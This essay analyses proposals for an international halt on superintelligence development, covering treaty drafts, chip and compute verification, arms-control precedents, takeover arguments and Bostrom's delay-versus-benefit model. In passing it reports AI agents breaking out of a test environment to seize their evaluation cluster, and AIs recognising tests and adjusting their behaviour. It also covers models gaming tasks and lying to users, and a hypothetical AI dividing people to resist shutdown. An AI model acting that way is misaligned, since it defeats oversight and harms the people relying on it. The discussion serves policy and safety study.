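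The team also softened the rules on research. The first version would have restricted nearly any improvement to the methods behind frontier AI, and all research on AI by means other than machine learning, even if it produced no advances. It suggested monitoring researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs. For penalties, it cited a provision of the 1946 Act under which people who shared nuclear secrets with treasonous intent could face execution. By November the team had removed the monitoring of whereabouts and any mention of the death penalty.

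In exchange, the later draft controls medium-sized training runs more tightly. The first version had no list of approved techniques, and a developer who heard nothing for 30 days could go ahead. Both drafts limit clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, twice the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares give in their book and had called clearly safe. MIRI thought the higher limit was probably safe for some time yet.

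MIRI doesn't claim that either of its drafts is ready to sign. In a preface to the earlier draft, MIRI warned that its authors weren't policy experts and had "possibly made some foolish mistakes". Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They think the limit on clusters might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, and that the deadlines for answering complaints and the gaps between review conferences may need to be shorter. They suspect their definition of AI is too broad, since it might cover a spellchecker. They leave the precise definition of an AI chip and many details of the monitoring to unwritten annexes.

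The articles of the November draft also omit more basic terms, including how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect and what conditions must be met before members could lift the ban. Possible conditions appear only in the commentary. The precedents cited are meant to show that governments have accepted similar measures before, not that those measures would work against superintelligence.

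### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign the whole agreement at once, so they sketch a six-stage path, which they describe as hypothetical rather than recommended.

In the first stage, the United States and China declare that they won't be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. This would build on their 2024 understanding that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Both also start tracking their own chips and funding research on verification. In the second stage, they open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.

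They negotiate limits only in the third stage, while testing inspections on each other's data centers. In the fourth, the agreement takes effect and opens to other countries. In the fifth, the world uses the time to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The last stage is the safe creation of superintelligence, which the halt is supposed to make possible.

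Arms control has often developed this way. The United States and the Soviet Union installed their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting strategic missiles. The first two stages of this plan likewise don't require anyone to train a smaller AI or buy fewer chips. But nuclear weapons didn't become much easier to build in those nine years, whereas Scher and colleagues argue that every year of delay leaves more hardware to find and more capable AIs to contain. In its notes to the book's draft, MIRI advised against starting with smaller steps that only kept open the option of a later shutdown, because it thought the situation was already out of hand and might not become much clearer before it was too late.

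## Whether a halt could be verified and would last

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give up its strongest AI projects on the other's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), an independent study of how to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, such as a government's claim to have complied with a requirement. Under a halt, governments would make claims about where their chips are, what the chips are computing and what their researchers are working on. Inspectors could check where most chips are with existing methods. They have only crude ways of checking what the chips compute, and nobody has a good way of checking what researchers are working on.

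### Where the chips are

MIRI's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into two steps. Inspectors first locate the AI chips, either through owners' declarations and site visits or by tracking new chips from the factory. They then monitor those chips. Visits could begin immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras require no new technology, but a country would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

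A chip that reported its own position would avoid that intrusion and might reveal only its general location. But Scher and colleagues consider such remote methods immature, and note that an owner could refuse the software update that would make a chip report its position.

Large data centers are hard to hide. Scher (2025) pointed out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a large town. Companies also like to advertise their big sites. Scher was less sure that small sites could be found. He hoped that most owners would obey a law requiring them to report their chips, and that whistleblowers would expose some of the rest. But if China announced that its citizens had handed over their chips, the United States would still have to verify that.

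New chips are easier to track because, Scher thinks, about three factories make the main processors for all of them, though he called that figure speculative. Existing export controls give little reason to expect that chips can be tracked after they leave the factory. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), smugglers carry restricted American chips into China, and Chinese companies legally rent others in data centers abroad. But a halt would place inspectors with both the seller and the buyer, which current export rules don't do.

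Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unsupervised chips, not on their share of the total. They are responding to the hope some people have that new chips will soon outnumber old ones so heavily that nobody needs to find the old ones. Suppose the world has ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 99% of them. If each of the missing 100,000 does 10^15 useful operations a second, the draft's estimate for a skilled team, together they could do 10^27 operations in about four months, 50 times as many as training GPT-4 took. Running them all in one place would take as much electricity as a city uses, which somebody would probably notice. If they were scattered in small lots, they would be much harder to find but also much less useful.

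### What the chips compute

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they need to know whether it is running an existing AI or training a new one. Under the draft, they could rule out most training by slowing the connections between chips. In a typical large training run, groups of chips work on different portions of the data, and after every step they exchange the changes they have calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is about a terabyte. Over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, that takes more than five minutes, so in a run of 100,000 steps the exchanges alone would take about a year. The same connection would barely delay sending a chatbot's answer, which is only a few kilobytes.

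Inspectors could install such limits with ordinary networking equipment, but Scher raised several unsettled questions, including how many chips can stay fully connected and how slow the other connections should be. The limits will stop working if researchers learn to train AI models with much less communication between chips.

Inspectors who rerun a random sample of declared jobs are much more likely to catch a large forbidden run than a small one, because the operator has to falsify more jobs to hide it. If they rerun 1% of jobs and the operator has falsified 100, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^100). If the operator has falsified 500, the chance is over 99%. Sampling doesn't catch work that the operator never declared, and slight differences between chips can make a truthfully declared job look falsified.

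Amodo Design, a British hardware company, is testing a way to narrow the first of those gaps. Its pilot repeats a cluster's inference on a separate server and checks whether the agreed model accounts for all the cluster's network traffic. If any traffic is unexplained, inspectors know they haven't seen everything. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a related prototype, which runs on the systems that serve its customers and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

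Scher regards chips that report their own work as the gold standard, since they could describe that work in detail. But the government that owns the chips may try to defeat the mechanism with all the time and expertise a state can supply, and current chips aren't secure enough to withstand such an effort.

Amodo's chief executive, Tom Milton, estimates that only about 50 engineers in the world work on verifying computation. He compares this with Project Vela, on which the United States spent billions of dollars to detect nuclear tests. Engineers have to design the verification hardware, test its security and manufacture it, and both sides have to try to break it before either will trust it. Milton thinks that if governments struck a deal next month, their only option would be to shut down data centers entirely.

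Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, is similarly doubtful. He expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese presidents into an emergency agreement. But he told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States can't yet confidently confirm that China has stopped. Scher and colleagues were more optimistic, writing in 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at the time.

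These judgments conflict less than they seem to. Under the draft agreement, operators who can't satisfy the inspectors must switch their chips off, and a camera and an electricity meter are enough to confirm that they have. Governments could therefore already verify a halt at the sites they know about, but only a very expensive one in which the chips are off. Under the draft, people could also keep using today's AI during the halt, and governments need the unfinished technology to verify that kind of halt. Harris's doubt is still justified for sites that governments don't know about.

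### What researchers work on

Scher called verifying a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. He and his colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and also on inspecting the medium-sized training runs that the agreement permits. An unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

Inspectors would detect a new algorithm only when somebody used it in front of them. A chip has a serial number and needs electricity, but an algorithm may fit on a page, and a scientist can think of one without doing anything visible. Officials can notice when a famous researcher stops publishing or moves to a military laboratory, but a small team that had always worked there would be much harder to notice.

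What the people are doing also matters less if AIs do the research. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. According to Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, METR found that progress there was about twice as fast as before and credited AI with roughly 80% of it. The finding covers only one company, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted much of the report.

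If the finding is even roughly right, the draft agreement's reason for leaving existing AIs mostly alone is already out of date. A device like Amodo's could confirm that a cluster is running only an approved model, but not whether someone had asked that model for a better training algorithm. Checking that would require the more invasive inspections the draft was meant to avoid.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

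If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a training run of size *C* produces what a run of *C* × *r*^*t* would produce now. With a threefold yearly improvement, a run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would in three years match a run of 2.7×10^25 FLOP now, slightly more than GPT-4 took. With a sixfold improvement, it would match a run of about 2.2×10^26 FLOP.

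| Yearly improvement | What 10^24 FLOP buys after three years, in today's terms | Where the ceiling must be by then to hold ability constant | The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, lowered to match | Time until today's 10^24 result costs 10^22, which needs no permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8×10^24 | 1.3×10^23 | 2 | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.7×10^25 | 3.7×10^22 | 0.6 | 4.2 years |
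| Sixfold | 2.2×10^26 | 4.6×10^21 | 0.07 | 2.6 years |

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, whose margin of error ran from slightly under twofold a year to slightly over fivefold. The table shows that a fixed ceiling remains useful for a good while at twofold, but at sixfold it has lost most of its effect before the treaty's first review conference.

METR's finding suggests that the older estimates may be too low for a laboratory full of capable AIs. If a doubled pace meant that two years of algorithmic improvement now took one, the yearly efficiency gain would rise from threefold to ninefold. After three years, 10^24 FLOP would then achieve what had taken 7.3×10^26 FLOP at the start. But METR measured progress in general, not efficiency alone. The rate would also probably fall under a halt, which would forbid the large experiments that researchers usually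 use to test new methods.

A government can compensate by lowering the ceiling, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but officials need to know how fast methods are improving. Scher wants inspectors to watch medium-sized runs partly to learn whether AIs are becoming more capable and why. But the inspectors would learn nothing about improvements kept secret by their discoverers, who are the people they most need to worry about.

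The limit on unsupervised hardware would also have to fall. A high-end gaming card has roughly a sixth of the computing power of an H100. With a threefold yearly improvement, the limit would fall to a single gaming card in about four years, and the coalition would have to register home computers. With a sixfold improvement, this would happen in about two and a half years.

A ban on research slows the improvement itself, and even an imperfect ban would help. If it prevented half of each year's progress (on the logarithmic scale), the 4.2 years in the table's threefold row would become 8.4. If it prevented nine tenths, they would become 42. This is the best argument for the ban, because a fair amount of leakage would still leave decades for alignment research. These figures hold only if progress is steady, and a single discovery as large as the transformer could use up many years of that margin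 at once.

How long the halt lasts depends mainly on the research ban, which is the part of the agreement inspectors are least able to check. Better chip tracking can make the halt harder to break in its first few years, but it can't stop the amount of hardware needed to build superintelligence from shrinking.

AIs can also improve in ways that a limit on training doesn't restrict. OpenAI's o-series models, for example, do better on hard problems when they use more computation on each answer. That computation happens while people are using the AI, so it doesn't count toward the training limit. Scher and colleagues took this as an early sign that their agreement might become less effective if governments delayed it.

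### Secret projects

Hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. A thousand chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, can do about 3×10^25 operations in a year, or one and a half times as many as GPT-4's training used. If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after three years the same chips could do in a year what would take about 8.5×10^26 operations with today's algorithms. A hidden site that inspectors could safely miss in the first year of a halt might therefore be a serious threat in the fourth.

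Scher and colleagues don't think large secret government AI facilities exist yet. They expect some governments to build them once they understand how superintelligence would affect their power, and cite this as a reason to act early. Spies would be more likely to notice a new site under construction than to find one that had been operating quietly for years.

Without a ban, developers have an incentive to train in a few huge data centers, since that is most efficient. Under a ban, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects violators to work covertly, for instance by spreading a run over many sites. This would make training slower and less efficient, and each extra site would involve more people who might talk. How much slower and less efficient depends on the state of the art in distributed training.

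Models that companies have already released pose a separate problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster (ERR's *TI pioneer*) that within about a year such models might be so capable that releasing them would amount to handing billions of people a weapon. He thinks that nobody can stop software from spreading, and that manufacturers should therefore build into every chip a lock that its owner can't remove. Such a lock wouldn't affect chips that people already own, and it would have to withstand attacks by governments, which Scher says current chips can't do.

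For now, the released models matter mainly as a starting point for further training, which the draft restricts. If one of them proved dangerous without further training, the training limits wouldn't help, and the coalition would have to control who could run it. That would be much harder, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one.

A government might also cheat openly. Suppose a member has kept a million H100-equivalents in declared data centers to run chatbots. If it expelled the inspectors and removed their equipment, those chips could in theory do 10^27 operations in 12 days. In practice, reconnecting the machines and preparing a run would take weeks or months, which is still very little time for sanctions to work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

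Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal keeps the chips because people want to use them, and they trust that good monitoring and a firm willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Suspicion could also end a halt, even if nobody was cheating. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

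### A treaty that worked and one that didn't

Proponents of a halt often point to arms control. Governments can sign a treaty before the technology to verify it is ready, but they tend to leave out activities they can't monitor. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, two months before the first Vela detection satellites went into orbit. The treaty didn't cover underground tests, largely because the three governments couldn't agree on how to check for them. The Center for Humane Technology therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues, in its introduction to a podcast episode on AI verification, that nuclear agreements became possible only after engineers had built the means to check them.

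The parties to the INF Treaty of 1987 mostly kept it. By the 1991 deadline, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from each country watching the other. Both countries complied during the inspections, which ended in 2001. The serious dispute came in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

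The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly enlarged its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the program was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that did some real pharmaceutical work. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. They learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

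Chips are easier to monitor than algorithm research. Like missiles, they come from a few factories and inspectors can count them, and a large number of them can't do much without a power station. Algorithm research is more like the Soviet bioweapons program, Biopreparat. A small group can do it in an ordinary building, the same work has innocent uses, and there may be nothing for inspectors to find except what people know. Whistleblowers may not fill that gap, since tens of thousands of people kept Biopreparat secret for about fifteen years. The Soviet Union was a police state that hardly anyone could leave, so an American laboratory would probably leak much sooner. It is less clear whether a Chinese laboratory would.

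Scher himself lists other differences. Governments own nearly all nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. Most people already regard nuclear and biological weapons as dangerous, but many see AI as useful, and the abilities that make it more useful also make it more dangerous. He offers the treaties as evidence that regulating AI isn't a crazy idea, but doesn't claim that they make it easy.

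He thinks one difference favors a halt. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders and everyone else, so a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating. The Soviet leaders cheated because they expected to benefit. This argument is sound for a government that fully accepts MIRI's view, but a government can fear superintelligence and still want an AI slightly better than its rival's. It might secretly train one, intending to stop well short of the danger. Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. A government that cheated a little would also be unable to see where the danger begins, and fewer people would be watching for it.

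### Christiano on shutting AI down

Paul Christiano, who had criticized pivotal acts in 2022, gave three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He was then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself. He published the text with Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wrote the introduction. In it, Christiano says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defines a takeover as AIs with their own goals running the world, when a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the U.S. military.

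The second lecture, listed in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) as "Staying in control of self-improving AI", addressed the objection that people could just turn the machines off. Christiano argued that if recent progress continues, within four years there could be billions of AIs that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. Wiblin's summary lists their likely advantages as hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

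Christiano's case against an easy shutdown is largely political. He thinks a company or country that gives up AI takes a risk if its rivals keep using it (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). A shutdown therefore needs many people to agree, and an AI could interfere while they try to. Christiano expects that it could recruit human allies or turn people with conflicting goals against one another (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). If a government took drastic action, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether an AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power, and they might side with the AI without realizing it.

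He had some recent evidence that AIs can behave this way, at least in part. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the cluster that was running their evaluation. Wiblin summarizes this as almost the same sequence a takeover attempt would follow, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize control of anything larger. The incident supports what Christiano says about hacking, but it provides much less evidence about whether an AI could split a society during a crisis.

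Proponents of a halt respond that governments should stop development before such an AI exists. Scher and colleagues reject pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. If governments halt in time, inspectors will face companies and other governments, which may cheat but can't copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than the inspectors. A register of chips would also help in an emergency because officials would know which buildings to shut down, though it wouldn't help them persuade a divided public that they should.

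Christiano similarly said in his last lecture that developers should probably slow down immediately, by not training bigger and smarter models, until they have the infrastructure to slow down later. He thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which is too little time to start building that infrastructure. He also said that AIs can now recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior. That is another reason for inspectors to limit computing power instead of waiting for a test to show that a model is dangerous.

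Paul Christiano's reasons for wanting better security also apply to a halt. On a November 2026 podcast, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He worries that a company might build a very powerful AI, hold it back for safety, and then have the AI or the technique for making it stolen. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him as seeing "a good chance" of this. The later a halt began, the more valuable the files companies would have to guard while it lasted. A thief who stole a finished model wouldn't need to carry out a forbidden training run.

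The proponents' answer therefore depends on how soon governments act. The draft leaves existing AIs running, so people would keep relying on them. If one proved dangerous, the coalition would face the kind of shutdown that Christiano describes. The draft's slower timetable allows two years to bring the smallest covered clusters under supervision. Christiano said in Toronto that there was a material risk of a takeover within six to eighteen months.

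## What a halt would cost, and when it would end

If governments acted in time and the halt held, people would go without whatever an aligned superintelligence could have given them until it ended. Scher and colleagues accept that loss, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead in AI, because they think racing ahead is worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, has tried to calculate how much delay is worth the losses it causes.

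### The people who die while waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging, so "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summed up the paper's advice as "we should go for it" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*.

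Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed the same as a healthy 20-year-old's. If a launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

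His second model allows for waiting. Everyone has a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at *p*₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait until another year of safety research would save fewer expected years of life than ordinary deaths would take away.

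| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | At once | At once | At once | Never launch |
| 1% of its current level | At once | At once | At once | Wait 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Most of these waits are short, and Bostrom presents the paper partly as an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. But they think the risk is close to 99% and that alignment research is making very little progress. With those figures, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of decades, or forever, so the two sides disagree mostly about which numbers to put into it.

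The best launch date also depends heavily on some of its other assumptions. At a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the year before, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the extra centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice. Aversion to risk favors waiting longer, while giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor favors launching sooner.

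The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people is only about 0.8% a year. The actual rate is lower because most people die old. Putting 0.8% into the formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait to about 19 years. The right figure is somewhere between the two, because people alive now will be older by then and will die at a higher rate.

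The model counts only people alive today, and in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that this leaves out future generations, whose existence depends on humanity surviving. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity's chance of survival is highest when it waits about 38 years and launches at a risk of just under 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after nine years, at a risk of 19%.

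McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is more dangerous than everything else combined. MIRI clearly thinks AI is that dangerous.

Proponents of a halt can also point out that the draft agreement leaves research on drugs and diagnosis unrestricted, and that any success there would reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom himself says that if people became confident of a 90% reduction in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years.

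In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent". He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than a student does, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. His case also shows a weakness in the surgery comparison. A patient can refuse an operation, whereas a laboratory that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who thought the odds were terrible.

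### Who controls the computers

Somebody would have to enforce the halt for decades. Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that this would require a global government, which would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Bostrom has a similar fear about enforcement and adds that a ban might never end.

The US government has already tried to punish an AI company for limiting how it uses the company's systems. According to *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain threat after the company asked for a promise that its AI would not run autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic. Reason concludes that nobody should hand control of AI to the government, and that developers should build respect for liberty into the AI itself. The second recommendation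 would not work for a superintelligence if MIRI is right that developers can't reliably build any values into one.

Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strange argument for them to rely on, since they don't expect anyone to align a superintelligence in time. It should be more persuasive to opponents of a halt who are confident that alignment will succeed.

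Critics of pivotal acts had warned that a laboratory would become a world government. State control has the important advantage of granting less power. The laboratory would own an AI strong enough to impose any policy it liked, whereas the draft gives its members inspectors, registers and a legal right to stop certain projects. China and the United States would also watch each other, and neither could change the rules alone.

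In other ways state control is worse:

- A laboratory might disable chips without knowing who owned them, but a research ban requires officials to keep track of scientists, possibly for decades.
- Governments already have police and prisons, which they could use against critics as well as violators.
- A laboratory would have to overcome hostile states, but no stronger institution would stand above a coalition of the most powerful ones.
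- The draft moves small clusters into large, registered sites, where a government planning to seize them would know exactly where to go.

The veto protects the United States and China from each other, but not Chinese scientists from the Chinese government or Brazil from a policy that both powers support. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls. These safeguards would help most in countries with independent courts.

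Andrea Miotti proposed an international agency in his 2023 treaty, but in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he now calls for a coalition of strong countries with no global regulator. Each country would ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from building it. This avoids creating one dangerous institution, but each government would supervise its own ban, and the strongest would decide what to do about other countries.

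Bostrom thinks an international ban would have one advantage over a national moratorium. If it covered every new frontier system and governments could verify compliance, no army could secretly continue development and gain the means to stage a coup. But he thinks such a ban is more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

### How a halt could backfire

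Belrose expected a pause to make AI more dangerous as well as delay it. She argued that the computing power GPUs provide per dollar would keep doubling every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. When the pause ended, developers could suddenly train far stronger models, a situation AI researchers call a hardware overhang. She considered such a sudden jump in ability the main danger, because researchers would have little time to correct mistakes.

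Her numbers assume that hardware research continues, as it would have under most proposals in 2023. The draft agreement restricts work on better chips and lets the Executive Council limit production, which could prevent much of that overhang. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom still warns of an overhang in both hardware and algorithms. He adds that people would have had no chance to get used to living with intermediate systems.

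Algorithms could be the larger problem. Without a research ban, training might become three times as efficient each year. If the ban only halved that progress on a logarithmic scale, training would still become 3^10, or about 59,000, times as efficient over twenty years. If the ban stopped nine tenths of it, the improvement would be only ninefold. A coalition could leave the extra capacity unused and raise the training limit in steps, but only if it stayed orderly. If it collapsed, its former members would have strong reasons to hurry.

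Belrose also thought a pause would hurt safety research. Researchers improve an AI by observing what it does and correcting it, so she expected them to be left testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose systems to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she considered misleading. MIRI has admitted that its own program from that period failed, which weakens its case for decades more time.

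She was optimistic about learning from real systems partly because engineers can see and change every number inside an AI. She argued that training would remove a secret plan to harm people, since the plan wouldn't help the AI earn a better score. One commenter replied that a model could learn to behave well in its training environment and still betray people elsewhere, and that researchers couldn't reliably tell the difference.

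Evidence from later models partly supports the commenter. Scher and colleagues cite systems that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, especially systems trained to reason at length. Training can reward an AI for cheating if cheating earns a better score. But researchers learned this by studying advanced models, which is the kind of feedback Belrose wanted to preserve.

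The draft keeps existing AIs running, so a halt that began now would leave researchers with models much stronger than GPT-4, rather than the ones they had in 2019. They could study the same models for years instead of starting again with each new release, but they couldn't test whether their methods still worked on the next model. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view would gladly accept that loss, because they believe one of those later models would kill everyone.

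Bostrom would rather collect that information first and pause later, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they have AGI, then briefly delay its release while they study it. In one of his scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the following year. A system that started with a 50% risk would go into use with a risk of about 26%.

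The plan also depends on researchers being able to contain a system while they find out whether it is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would halt development before anyone builds a system that might need containing.

### What people would do with the time

Scher and colleagues would use the halt mainly for alignment research. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades because governments can end it early if the research goes well.

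Some AI companies hope to solve alignment much faster by having AIs do the research. Scher and colleagues concede this might work if companies were far more careful than they are today. But like Yudkowsky, they doubt an AI able to solve the problem would be safe to consult.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make human researchers smarter first. In If Anyone Builds It, under *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they explain that when people today think they have solved alignment, this is little evidence that they have. Smarter people might be better at recognizing bad solutions, including their own. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, in the same work, adds that smarter people might also design better treaties and institutions, but doesn't claim that enhancement would be easy or certain to work.

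tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defends human intelligence amplification (HIA) with a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make humanity safer. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. This is a reasonable argument about people in general, but smarter people could also build a superintelligence sooner. The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, considers it largely infeasible, and ethically very troubling, to restrict who gets enhanced. Some of the people it made smarter would therefore want to do exactly the research that the halt forbids.

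Enhancing human intelligence would also take a long time. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objected that it would arrive too late if AGI came within 15 years. A halt could remove that deadline if it lasted long enough. Children whose parents used genetic methods to make them more intelligent would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, even if the methods were ready today. Changing adult brains or running minds as software might be quicker, but nobody knows how to do either well enough.

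In Bostrom's simplest timing model, slightly more than half of the people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. But if the halt reduced the risk to 10%, it would still give the current population more expected years of life than an immediate launch, as long as today's risk is above about 56%. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% should refuse the halt, unless they also care about future generations.

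### When it would end

The draft agreement has no end date. Its commentary says it should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggests several conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers should have spent years solving problems in their field, and experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious project under global monitoring should do the building. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

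A public statement in late 2025 set a similar standard for ending a ban on superintelligence. Its signatories wanted "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support.

An inspector could not test for any of these conditions. The draft doesn't specify which experts would have to agree, how many, or how low the risk should be. A laboratory could spend years solving alignment problems in weak systems without learning whether its methods would work on a dangerous one, because the halt forbids building one.

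Even a direct test might not help much. Bostrom imagines one that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk would pass five independent tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would do so 33% of the time. Such tests can expose a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, but they can't easily distinguish a 10% chance of extinction from a 20% chance. They also can't be run until the system exists.

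Without a clear test, officials may keep postponing the decision to end the halt. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. The people in power might usually be healthy enough to wait a few more decades, and their successors might feel the same. Biologists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them once they had safety rules, but they had a much clearer idea of which accidents they were trying to prevent.

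The draft's procedures also make an orderly ending difficult. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block it from lifting the ban. But either could leave on twelve months' notice, and an impatient government would find that easier than winning agreement that superintelligence was safe. The halt could then end because one country wanted to build superintelligence first, which is the race it was meant to prevent.

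### Pacing instead of prohibition

In 2026, some employees and several chief executives of AI companies proposed pacing, which means slowing AI development without giving up its goal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for it in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation.

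Supporters of a ban object that slower progress still leads to superintelligence. Miotti says that pacing would "do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is nearly right if safety research is barely progressing. If a launch today would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 1% of its level each year, delaying the launch from three years from now to six reduces the risk only from 92% to 89%. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, the same delay reduces it from 69% to 50%, which is much better but still appalling.

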